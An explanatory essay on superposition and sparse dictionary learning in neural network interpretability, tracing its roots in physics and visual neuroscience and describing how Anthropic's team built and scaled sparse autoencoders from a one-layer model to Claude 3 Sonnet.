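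With a small training set, the feature directions showed no clear pattern. But when the researchers plotted the training examples, they formed a polygon, with one example at each corner. The network had stored the examples in superposition instead of the features, a simple illustration of memorisation. With a large training set, it stored five features as a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. As the training set grew between these sizes, performance on new data got worse before it got better, a pattern called double descent.

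According to the contribution statement, Olah predicted that the effect would appear in roughly this set-up, and Henighan produced it by carefully tuning the training settings. That work is closer to engineering than to physics. Lasenby, formerly a particle theorist, contributed significantly to explaining why features form pentagons. Among the physicists in both papers, only Kaplan is more clearly credited for theory.

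Jermyn, who was then working independently, replicated the study. He found the same three regimes, but his networks began to learn real features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original team could find out why. He then tested two hypotheses about what determines when this switch happens. The first was that a penalty on large weights eventually prevents memorisation, but a stronger penalty did not make the switch happen earlier. The second was that the network must see each feature several times in different combinations. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the switch came after each had appeared about ten times, at least in networks with two dimensions.

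Jermyn's argument about repeated examples reads much like a physicist's estimate, a kind of reasoning astrophysicists practise often. Suppose the training set has T examples and N features, each present in an example with probability p. Learning one feature helps on the Tp examples that contain it. Memorising one example that appears R times helps with its roughly Np active features each time it appears. The second benefit is larger when RNp exceeds Tp, so the network should memorise an example once R is greater than T/N, however rare the features are. Jermyn dropped all the constants and then tested the result. For larger values of T/N the threshold was about 0.4 T/N, but for small values the network needed more repeats than predicted.

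### Compressed sensing as a limit

None of this says how many features a network could possibly store. Compressed sensing offers an answer, in the form of a bound on the number of measurements, m, when at most k of the n numbers are nonzero:

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

The Ω means m must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets. For 10,000 features with 50 active, that expression is 50 × ln 200, or about 265.

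To apply the bound, Elhage and colleagues imagine a toy model that recovers every allowed input almost exactly, with weights that roughly preserve the lengths of sparse lists. They turn it into a compressed-sensing algorithm by running the model, keeping its k largest outputs, and adjusting those values until they agree exactly with h. Piotr Indyk and three co-authors had proved that no such algorithm works with fewer measurements than the bound requires, so the toy model cannot either.

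If each feature is active a fixed share p of the time, k grows with n, and the number of features per dimension can be at most a constant times 1/(p log(1/p)). Ignoring the constant, this limit on superposition rises from about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 to about 145 at p = 0.001.

The connection, which Schiefer and Dawn Drain clarified, gave the paper a theorem. The experiments did not depend on the theorem, and its assumptions are strict. For example, a network that stores two features as opposites cannot recover an input in which both are fully active. The authors describe the connection as not entirely straightforward.

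### What failed to carry over to real models

Elhage and colleagues had doubts about their geometry, which in some ways seemed "too elegant to be true". They expected real networks to have superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the polygons and the learning dynamics.

Their caution was justified, because features in language models do not spread out evenly. Related features cluster together, some concepts occupy several dimensions, and some quantities lie along curved paths called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a ring. Bricken and colleagues had already discussed problems with treating features as independent and nearly perpendicular in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

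An essay on the forum LessWrong, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that such structure is probably everywhere, and that a list of features leaves out the information in their positions. A researcher commenting on the essay agreed that the original picture was wrong but had found less structure. Among about 2,000 clusters of features in the language model Mistral-7B, only the days of the week and the months looked clearly interesting. It is still uncertain how common these shapes are.

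The toy model's main fault was probably that most of its experiments used features that occur independently, whereas real features often occur together. When Wattenberg and Olah gave the network correlated features, it put them at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged them if there was less still. Shi and colleagues review more recent toy models with correlated features, which produce clusters and rings like those in language models. Superposition still occurs in these models, but their features can't be compared to electrons that all repel one another equally.

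Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. They suggested that making a network robust would mean giving up some superposition. That prediction has also needed revision, because *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that training against such attacks can increase the number of features when the task is easy for the network's size, and reduces it when the task is hard.

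### Theory in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has moved from a few features to very large numbers, where statistical physics is more useful. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. All three were at MIT, where Jeff Gore is a physicist.

In narrow networks, the features split into a group with substantial directions and a group with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the network widened, the share of features with a substantial direction rose smoothly until all of them had one. The transition in this large system is therefore continuous, unlike the jump between two settings in the two-feature case.

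Guo and colleagues predicted where it happens by treating the interference on each feature as random noise, a standard technique in statistical physics. If E features are active on average, leaving a feature out increases the loss by an amount proportional to E/n. Including it increases the loss by an amount proportional to E² log(n/E)/(nm), because interference grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the number of dimensions. The two amounts are equal when m is proportional to E log(n/E).

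That is the same tradeoff between p and p² as before, but with width included. It is also the compressed-sensing formula. In 2022 the formula was a limit on what a network could do, only loosely connected to the experiments. Four years later, it turned out to describe where trained toy networks start to represent everything. Physics contributes more to this argument than it did to most of the original paper.

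Other results suggest that the compressed-sensing limit is optimistic for real networks. Reaching it requires an algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of h, and a layer in a language model does too little computation to run such a search. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear map has to read every combination of k active features, the necessary width grows almost as fast as k², so twice as many active features need nearly four times as many dimensions.

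Computing with features is harder than storing them. In theory, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, provided that only a few are active together. But Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, theoretical computer scientists, proved that a network with m neurons, a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute at most about m²/log m new features if it must handle any task in certain families. One specialised task may need fewer neurons.

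Theorists have also tried to explain why larger language models perform better. If a network of width m represents all its features in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so the loss from interference should halve when the width doubles. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu, Liu and Gore, tests this prediction on open language models and reports that the loss falls in inverse proportion to width to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), by a second group, reports that superposition in a toy model makes learning follow a power law over time with an exponent near 1, whatever the details of the data.

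The match with language models is encouraging, but it depends on treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature. The measurements also come from the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. Nobody has yet shown that interference between features causes the same pattern in earlier layers.

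## What did neuroscience contribute to dictionary learning?

In 2023, Anthropic's team minimised a formula to pull features out of superposition. The formula is nearly the same as one that two vision researchers published in 1996 to explain cells in the visual cortex, but the team applied it to a different kind of data and solved it with a faster method from machine learning. Trenton Bricken, who argued for dictionary learning at Anthropic, had studied sparse activity in brains and artificial networks for his doctorate.

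### Sparse coding of natural images

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered them in the late 1950s. Each cell responds to an edge or bar at a particular angle and scale in one small part of the visual field. By the 1990s physiologists had measured these properties in detail, but it was still unclear why the brain has cells like this.

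One idea was that the cells are adapted to the images an animal usually sees. Horace Barlow had proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons encode information in as few electrical impulses as possible. Several groups later trained algorithms on photographs to try to produce units that resembled simple cells. None produced a full set of units that each responded to one angle and one scale within a small area of the image.

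In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness alone could explain the cells. They described a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here I is the list of pixel brightnesses, each φ is a fixed pattern of light and dark, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this patch. They guessed that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe each natural image.

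A standard method, principal components analysis, finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. It measures only how pairs of pixels vary together, but an edge is an arrangement of many pixels. Olshausen and Field found that most of its patterns spread across the whole image patch and didn't resemble the patterns that any known cell responds to. Noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as photographs produced patterns that looked identical.

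They dropped the requirement for right angles and instead minimised a cost which, apart from a scaling constant, is

Σ (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term adds up the squared error at every pixel. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried three versions of S, including the absolute value |a|, and got similar results with each.

An example shows why this penalty produces sparseness. Suppose two descriptions fit an image equally well, one with strengths of 1 and 0 and the other with strengths of 0.71 and 0.71. The squares add up to about 1 in both cases, so penalizing squares would barely distinguish them. But if S is the absolute value, the penalty is λ for the first description and 1.42λ for the second, which favors the description that uses a single pattern.

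During training, the algorithm adjusted the strengths for each patch until the cost had almost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly to reduce the average cost. Olshausen and Field used 192 patterns and took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The patterns stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

Nearly all of the patterns turned into short edges at various positions, angles and scales. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells, so the match was good but not exact. The algorithm used no information about simple cells, which makes the resemblance more convincing. Olshausen and Field also listed what they had not explained, such as why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction. They expected that several other algorithms based on similar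 principles could produce the same patterns.

The 1996 experiment had fewer patterns than pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions. Such a code can describe the same image in many ways, and the penalty on activity selects a description that uses few patterns. A unit's activity then depends partly on whether another unit accounts for the same part of the image better, so the unit no longer behaves as a simple filter. They suggested that this might explain some small irregularities in how real simple cells respond. The overcomplete case is the relevant one for interpretability, because a network in superposition has more features than neurons.

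### Turning the method round

Elhage and colleagues noticed that they wanted to use sparse coding in the opposite direction from neuroscientists. The equation is the same, but neurons represent a different term in it.

| Part of the equation | Sparse coding of images | Dictionary learning on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data to explain | Brightness of pixels | Activations of neurons |
| Dictionary | Patterns of light and dark | Directions in activation space |
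| Sparse strengths | Activity of neurons | Strengths of features |

This change makes the results harder to check. Olshausen and Field could compare their units with cells that physiologists had already measured, but nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model. Interpretability researchers can instead change a feature and see whether the model's output changes in a way that fits the feature's apparent meaning. If it does, that is good evidence that the feature is real, because the dictionary was learned from the activations alone, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them.

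The change also means that the algorithm doesn't have to be one that brain cells could run. Later modellers doubted that the cortex could run Olshausen and Field's algorithm, because each connection would need information about many distant neurons, but that doesn't matter for analysing a language model.

Machine-learning researchers had used the method this way before Anthropic did. Bricken and colleagues cite several studies that applied sparse coding or sparse autoencoders to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Another group had applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, though with fewer directions than dimensions. So by 2022, a researcher could have learned the technique without reading any neuroscience.

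### Why sparse neurons were not enough

Before settling on dictionary learning, Anthropic's team tried a more literal way to borrow from neuroscience, which was to make the artificial neurons themselves sparse, like the units in Olshausen and Field's model. The researchers hoped to train a language model without superposition, so that each neuron would stand for one feature. They expected it to perform much worse than a normal model but still be very useful for research.

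Brian Chen produced models whose neurons usually fired alone, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated features. He explained this with a calculation for a single neuron, which gets a lower average penalty by firing for two of four equally common features than by firing for only one.

The advantage of mixing grows with the number of features. Suppose there are n equally common features, each of which predicts a different word, and the neuron fires for k of them. The model has to guess among k words when the neuron fires and among n − k words when it doesn't, so the average penalty is

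(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

Without a neuron, the penalty would be ln n for n features. With four features, a neuron that fires for one of them reduces the penalty by 0.56, and a neuron that fires for two reduces it by 0.69. With 100 features, a neuron that fires for one reduces the penalty by only 0.056, while a neuron that fires for 50 reduces it by 0.69. The reduction equals the information carried by whether the neuron is on or off, which is greatest when it fires half the time. A neuron that responds to one rare feature is easy to interpret but gives the rest of the model very little information.

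This argument depends on language models being trained with a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct word. If the same model had to minimise the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct word, the average penalty would be the same whether the neuron fired for one feature or for half of them. With n features, that penalty is (n − 2)/n, or 0.5 when there are four.

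Adam Jermyn, the former astrophysicist, had found a similar tie in loss in earlier research with two co-authors. They trained small networks on a compressed-sensing task and found some solutions with monosemantic neurons and others with very polysemantic ones, all with equal loss. This suggested that a change in training could steer a network towards monosemantic neurons without increasing its loss. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks indicated that the tie was specific to the task Jermyn's group had chosen. The team had also designed an activation function to make neurons easier to interpret, but it seems to have made some easier and others harder.

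The team concluded that changing a language model's design could not make every neuron represent a single concept. Neuroscience's method for finding sparse causes was therefore more useful to the team than the idea that neurons should be sparse.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one list of neuron activations, x, and rebuilds it as x̂:

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

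x̂ = W_d f + b_d

First it subtracts a constant list, b_d. Then the encoder multiplies the result by a grid of weights, W_e, adds an offset for each feature and sets negative totals to zero, which gives the feature strengths, f. Finally the decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, adds the results together and puts b_d back. The directions are the columns of W_d, and they are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average over many inputs of

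|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The strengths are never negative, so this is Olshausen and Field's penalty with the absolute value as S. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The penalty also means that the autoencoder tends to underestimate the strength of the features it finds and to miss faint ones. If a feature has true strength s and the autoencoder gives it strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.8 comes out as 0.75, and any feature weaker than 0.05 comes out as zero.

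A sparse autoencoder differs from Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm mainly in how it finds the strength of each feature. Their algorithm ran a new search for every image, whereas an autoencoder computes the strengths in a single pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as an approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms, and it can fail on problems that those algorithms solve.

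For example, two neurons can store three features whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose the encoder measures how far the activations point along each direction, with all offsets at zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the measurements are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.4, the measurements are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, so the encoder misses the second feature and underestimates the first. A search for the combination of features that reproduces the activations with the smallest total strength would find 0.8 and 0.4.

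Bricken and colleagues tried several of the stronger methods but preferred autoencoders for two reasons. First, they thought they needed a very large and varied set of activations to find a language model's features, and an autoencoder can easily train on billions of examples. Second, a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. Solving the problem exactly is so hard that a neural network certainly isn't doing it. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles a layer of the model, so it should have about the same ability to access features.

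The second reason is sensible but hard to test, since it depends on what the rest of the model can read. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), however, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah wrote that autoencoders were more fragile than standard dictionary learning and more sensitive to their settings. They hoped to find a method with the advantages of both.

Several changes improved the autoencoder. The team let the encoder and decoder use different weights, whereas many autoencoders use the same weights for both. When two features have similar directions, their encoder weights can then tilt away from each other, which reduces confusion between them. At four points in training, the team also restarted units that had not fired for 12,500 steps, giving them new directions chosen to favour inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

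The team had practised on simpler problems first. In a note for its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, it described trying various dictionary learning algorithms on networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer that recognise handwritten digits. Many of the resulting features corresponded clearly to individual digits.

In another experiment, reported in May 2023, Anthropic researchers made artificial data in 32 dimensions so that they knew the true number of features. They measured how much information they needed to record both the dictionary and the strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to record, but it can make the strengths sparser, so that they take less. The total was lowest when the dictionary had the true number of features, and the researchers wondered whether they could define features as the simplest description of the activations. On the real language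 model, however, the measure did not generally match their judgement of which features made sense.

### What the team found in 2023

For the main experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 8 billion lists of activations from the layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. In the run they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on a large sample of text and another 292 fired less than once in a million tokens.

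One feature in this run responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98 per cent of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The one most closely correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest value, the model continued in Arabic script.

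The team chose that example because it was easy to analyse, so Jermyn also scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific explanation that fit both the text that activates the feature or neuron and the words it makes more likely. To avoid looking only at the strongest examples, he scored 412 separate ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

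A gap that large is hard to dismiss, although it rests on one co-author's judgement. The team also asked Claude to explain each feature and then use the explanation to pick out the words that the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a model whose weights they had shuffled at random. This exposed a weakness in their other automated test, in which Claude used an explanation of a feature to predict when it would fire. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than features from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, which makes them easy to explain and predict but shows nothing about what a model has learned. The real features did better on Jermyn's ratings.

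To measure how much of the layer's work the features capture, the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79 per cent of the benefit the layer normally provides, and 94.5 per cent when the autoencoder had 131,072 features. The features probably capture less than these figures suggest. The researchers mention in an appendix that a model trained from scratch with a much smaller layer can reach similar percentages, and they expected the missing part to contain many rare features.

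The features were fairly reproducible. The team trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

But the number of features was not fixed. The dictionary of 512 had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three activated mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. Still larger dictionaries divided base64 further. Olshausen and Field also chose the number of their patterns in advance, but they were asking what kind of pattern would appear, so they did not need a true number. Not having one is a more serious problem for researchers who want a complete list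 of what a model represents.

### How sparse coding reached Anthropic

Bricken's interest in sparse representations came from research on memory. In his first semester at Harvard, his final project for a class with Cengiz Pehlevan became a paper on sparse distributed memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva developed in 1988. The model stores each item in a few neurons out of a very large number. Bricken and Pehlevan showed that, under certain conditions, reading from such a memory closely approximates attention, the operation in a transformer that determines how much the words in a passage affect one another.

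Bricken then joined Gabriel Kreiman's lab. On his website, Bricken says his doctoral research investigated how far machine learning and neuroscience converge. He was also a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, which Olshausen directs.

His 2023 paper with Rylan Schaeffer, Olshausen and Kreiman is the closest of his doctoral projects to the work at Anthropic. In one experiment, they trained a network with a single layer of 10,000 neurons to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. With enough noise, only a small share of the neurons fired for each image, and many neurons came to respond to edges, as Olshausen and Field's units had. The network was already an autoencoder with sparse units, but its sparsity came from noise instead of a penalty on activity, and it was trained on images instead of activations.

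Bricken therefore came to Anthropic with practical experience of wide, sparse networks, some of which seems to have been useful. The number of units in an autoencoder that stop firing depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. Bricken and colleagues note that their results on this agree with those in one of his earlier papers.

According to the contribution statement, Bricken argued for using sparse autoencoders and was the first on the project to implement them. Others also contributed to the idea. Lee Sharkey and co-workers at Conjecture had already tried the method, and according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, Bricken was among those who repeated their result on artificial data. Henighan, a physicist, and Olah had also listed worries about standard dictionary learning that pointed towards Sharkey's approach.

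Bricken (2025) included *Towards Monosemanticity* as the last of four chapters in his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, where he writes that the paper's method builds directly on research into how the brain represents images. He had some reason to emphasise the connection, since the theme of the thesis is that brains and AI systems use similar methods. In the abstract of the original paper, Bricken and colleagues say more broadly that they build on earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics.

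Dictionary learning may also influence neuroscience. In his thesis, Bricken argues that the conditions that make superposition useful in a language model probably exist in the brain too. Neuroscientists have long discussed a similar idea, called population coding. If he is right, real neurons may also mix many features, and a sparse autoencoder might separate them. He mentions new collaborations to try this on brain recordings. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) similarly proposes using sparse coding to extract features from both artificial and biological networks, then measuring how well those features match concepts that people can understand. Neuroscientists who adopted this approach would be treating the activity of neurons as the data to explain, as Anthropic's team did.

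## How did scientists and engineers divide the work of making dictionary learning scale?

The work people did on the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* often didn't match their degrees. A former particle theorist, for example, built software tools. In 2024 the team applied the same method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. This took much more engineering, and the division between science and engineering became somewhat clearer.

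### The division of tasks in 2023

Bricken and colleagues describe what each of the paper's 24 authors did, but not what they had studied. The last column of this table gives the fields of five authors who came from other sciences. A dash does not mean that the people in that row lack scientific training.

| Task | People | Training in another science |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up the training | Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Tom Conerly | Bricken: systems biology |
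| Refining the algorithm and its settings | Bricken, Templeton | Bricken: systems biology |
| Tools for training very small language models | Robert Lasenby | Particle theory |
| Interface for exploring features | Brian Chen, with Shan Carter | – |
| Rubric for rating features | Nick Turner, Adam Jermyn | Jermyn: physics, astronomy |
| Scoring features by hand | Jermyn | Physics, astronomy |
| Comparing features between models | Joshua Batson, with engineering support from Bricken and Tom Henighan | Batson: mathematics; Bricken: systems biology; Henighan: physics |
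| Designing measures of success | Batson, Chris Olah, Templeton, Bricken | Batson: mathematics; Bricken: systems biology |
| Drafting the main text | Olah, Batson, Jermyn | Batson: mathematics; Jermyn: physics, astronomy |
| Leading the project | Henighan, after Tristan Hume | Henighan: physics |
| Managing the team | Carter | – |

Bricken's tasks are the closest match to his academic background, since he had worked with wide, sparse networks as a doctoral student. But much of his other work was software engineering. He helped scale up the training, built the first version of the interface that Chen replaced, and ran the tests in which Claude explained features.

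Batson's work on comparing models is a looser match. To find out whether two models had learned the same feature, the team had to decide what "the same" means. One can compare when two features fire, or how much each raises or lowers the probability of every possible next token. For the Arabic feature, the correlation between two models was 0.91 by the first measure and 0.23 by the second. For a pair of features that fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, it was 0.98 by the first measure and negative by the second.

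The second measure was misleading because it counts every token equally. Both PLOS ONE features made a full stop much more likely, as the citation format requires. Their other effects were mostly on tokens that the model already considered very unlikely, so these effects hardly mattered. The team therefore calculated, at each point in a sample of text,

f(t_j) × v(t_{j+1})

Here f(t_j) is the feature's strength at one token, and v(t_{j+1}) is the feature's effect on the token that came next. Tokens that rarely come next now have little effect on the measure. By this measure, features that fired on the same text usually also helped to predict the same tokens. A mathematician may well be good at choosing a definition like this, but the rest of the analysis was ordinary statistics.

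The physicists' tasks had less to do with their training. Lasenby's tools let colleagues train extremely small language models and try out designs with sparse neurons. Henighan led the project, helped maintain its code, and made displays of what the model wrote when the team held a feature at a fixed value.

Some of the work didn't need a specialist. Colleagues from elsewhere in Anthropic helped explore the dictionary's contents at a "Feature Party".

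Scientists and engineers depended on each other most when they had to decide whether a training run had succeeded. Machine-learning engineers can usually judge a run by a single number, its loss on new data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for dictionary learning but found nothing satisfactory. Reading the features was a better test, but it was too slow to repeat after every change of settings.

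Templeton and Bricken relied partly on how often each feature fired. In one run the features formed two groups, one firing about once in 100,000 tokens and the other about once in 10 million. Almost all the features that the researchers examined in the more active group made sense, but almost none in the rarer group did. Templeton and Bricken could then judge a new setting quickly by counting the features in the more active group. This shortcut depended on the researchers' reading of the features, which the team describes as anecdotal.

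### Memory, storage and shuffling

After the 2023 paper, Anthropic advertised for research engineers, saying that superposition had changed from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge".

The autoencoder that the team studied most closely in 2023 had 512 inputs and 4,096 features, so its encoder and decoder each had about 2 million weights. Bricken and colleagues also imagined an autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons, whose encoder and decoder would each have about 10 billion weights.

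At four bytes per weight, 20 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes, about as much memory as a leading GPU had in 2023. Training needs about 320 gigabytes, not counting the data, because the program also has to store a gradient for each weight, which shows which way to adjust it, and two running averages per weight for Adam, the team's training method.

The autoencoder therefore has to be spread over several chips. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, credit Templeton with the code that did this for Claude 3 Sonnet. The features are usually divided among the chips, which works well because each feature's strength can be computed without knowing the others. With eight chips and 34 million features, each chip could hold about 4 million. Every chip receives the same activations, computes the strengths of its own features and adds up their directions, weighted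 by strength, to make a partial reconstruction. The chips then add the eight partial reconstructions together, and this step accounts for most of the data they need to share.

Storing the activations was a separate problem. For the 2023 paper, the team ran its small model on 40 million passages of text and saved the activations for 250 tokens from each, which made 10 billion lists of 512 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 10 terabytes. A larger model has longer lists, so its activations take up more space for the same number of tokens.

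The lists also need to be in random order. Tokens from the same passage have similar activations, and the autoencoder trained on batches of 8,192 lists. If a whole batch came from a few passages, the autoencoder would fit those passages. Bricken and colleagues also found that repetitive data left more units that never fired.

Anthropic described its solution in a 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a second-hand summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of data, far more than fits in a computer's memory. At first, a machine read the entire dataset to produce each chunk of shuffled output. This took days, and the team replaced it with a shuffle in several passes.

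Suppose each machine can shuffle 100 gigabytes in memory, so the output consists of 1,000 chunks. Reading all 100 terabytes for each chunk means reading 100,000 terabytes. With two passes, the machines first read the data once and put each list into one of 1,000 piles at random. Then they load each pile, shuffle it and save it. This takes 200 terabytes of reading, 500 times less. If 1,000 piles are too many to manage at once, the machines can sort the lists into 32 piles and then split each pile into 32 more, which gives 1,024.

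Jonathan Marcus wrote the shuffle for Claude 3 Sonnet with help from Conerly. Training in physics or neuroscience doesn't cover this kind of work, but anyone who has built large databases would recognise the problem.

Displaying the features was also difficult, because people judge a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. OwnYourAI.com reports that Anthropic searched 100 million data points to find these texts for millions of features. A table with a value for each of 34 million features at each point would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. But fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so only about 30 billion entries are nonzero. Anthropic divided these among many machines and combined the results in several steps.

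Other companies can now do this kind of engineering. Goodfire, an interpretability company, adapted software that normally serves a model to its users so that it also saved activations. Its *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes using this software to collect 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. At Anthropic, dictionary learning had become a routine tool by October 2025, when the Transformer Circuits Thread reported results from sparse autoencoders on models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

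### Were scaling laws a contribution of physics?

Training a large autoencoder takes a lot of computation, so the team wanted to choose good settings beforehand. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of computation, more features mean fewer steps.

Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two and looked for the lowest loss at each budget. The best loss fell roughly as a power law:

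loss ≈ A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and researchers can extend it to amounts of computation that nobody has tried yet. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster.

Anthropic left the units off some of its graphs, but made-up exponents can illustrate such a rule. If the best number of features grew as C^0.55, where C is the compute budget, the number of training steps would have to grow as C^0.45, because the two multiply to give C. A budget 100 times larger would then allow about 13 times as many features and 8 times as many steps. The team used its own figures to decide how long to train the largest dictionary, and a similar trend to narrow down the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

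This work required a number to minimise, which the team had lacked in 2023. By 2024 the researchers had found that a lower training loss usually went with more interpretable features, as long as they kept the penalty on activity fixed. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy but have little confidence that it is the best one.

Physicists played a large part in the original research on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan, who are listed first on the 2020 paper that made these laws well known, and Dario Amodei, who is listed last, all have doctorates in physics. Power laws are common in physics, and physicists are used to asking how a quantity changes as a system grows.

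By 2024, however, scaling laws were a standard part of machine learning. Anthropic says in its announcement of the Sonnet results, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), that the expertise came from training Claude. Lindsey, who ran some of the experiments and drew the graphs, trained as a neuroscientist. On its team page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic cites a co-author of the scaling-laws paper as an example of someone with a deep background in machine learning, and lists people from physics and astronomy separately.

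Physicists therefore helped to develop the method, and Henighan had direct experience of it. But a good machine-learning team without a physicist could have learned it from the published papers. People also quickly forget which field a method came from. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes dictionary learning as "borrowed from classical machine learning", although vision researchers had published nearly the same formula to explain cells in the visual cortex.

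### What the larger dictionaries contained

The team trained three autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. It has fewer dimensions than the neuron layers the team had studied before, so working with it took less computation, and it combines the output of all the earlier layers. Hoagy Cunningham, with Templeton's help, checked that the method still worked on the residual stream.

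| Units in the dictionary | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Working features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 11 |

Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were known to fire. Some of the others may be rare. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

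The features were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The most famous one fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

A feature for mistakes in code is stronger evidence that the method finds something useful. Craig Citro led its analysis. The feature fired on the typo "rihgt" for "right" in three programming languages, but not in ordinary English. It also fired on other errors, such as dividing by zero. Turning the feature up made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. When it was turned far down, Sonnet predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

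Lindsey also found a feature for functions that add. When the researchers artificially activated it, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

An essay responding to the paper, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most. It estimates by eye from a published graph that under 10 per cent of the bridge feature's activations are strong enough to fit its name. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, but say that the strongest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of the steering experiments, but anyone using a feature to trigger an alarm would still have to set the activation threshold carefully.

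The dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in text. A dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once every N words. A concept that occurs once in a billion words would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

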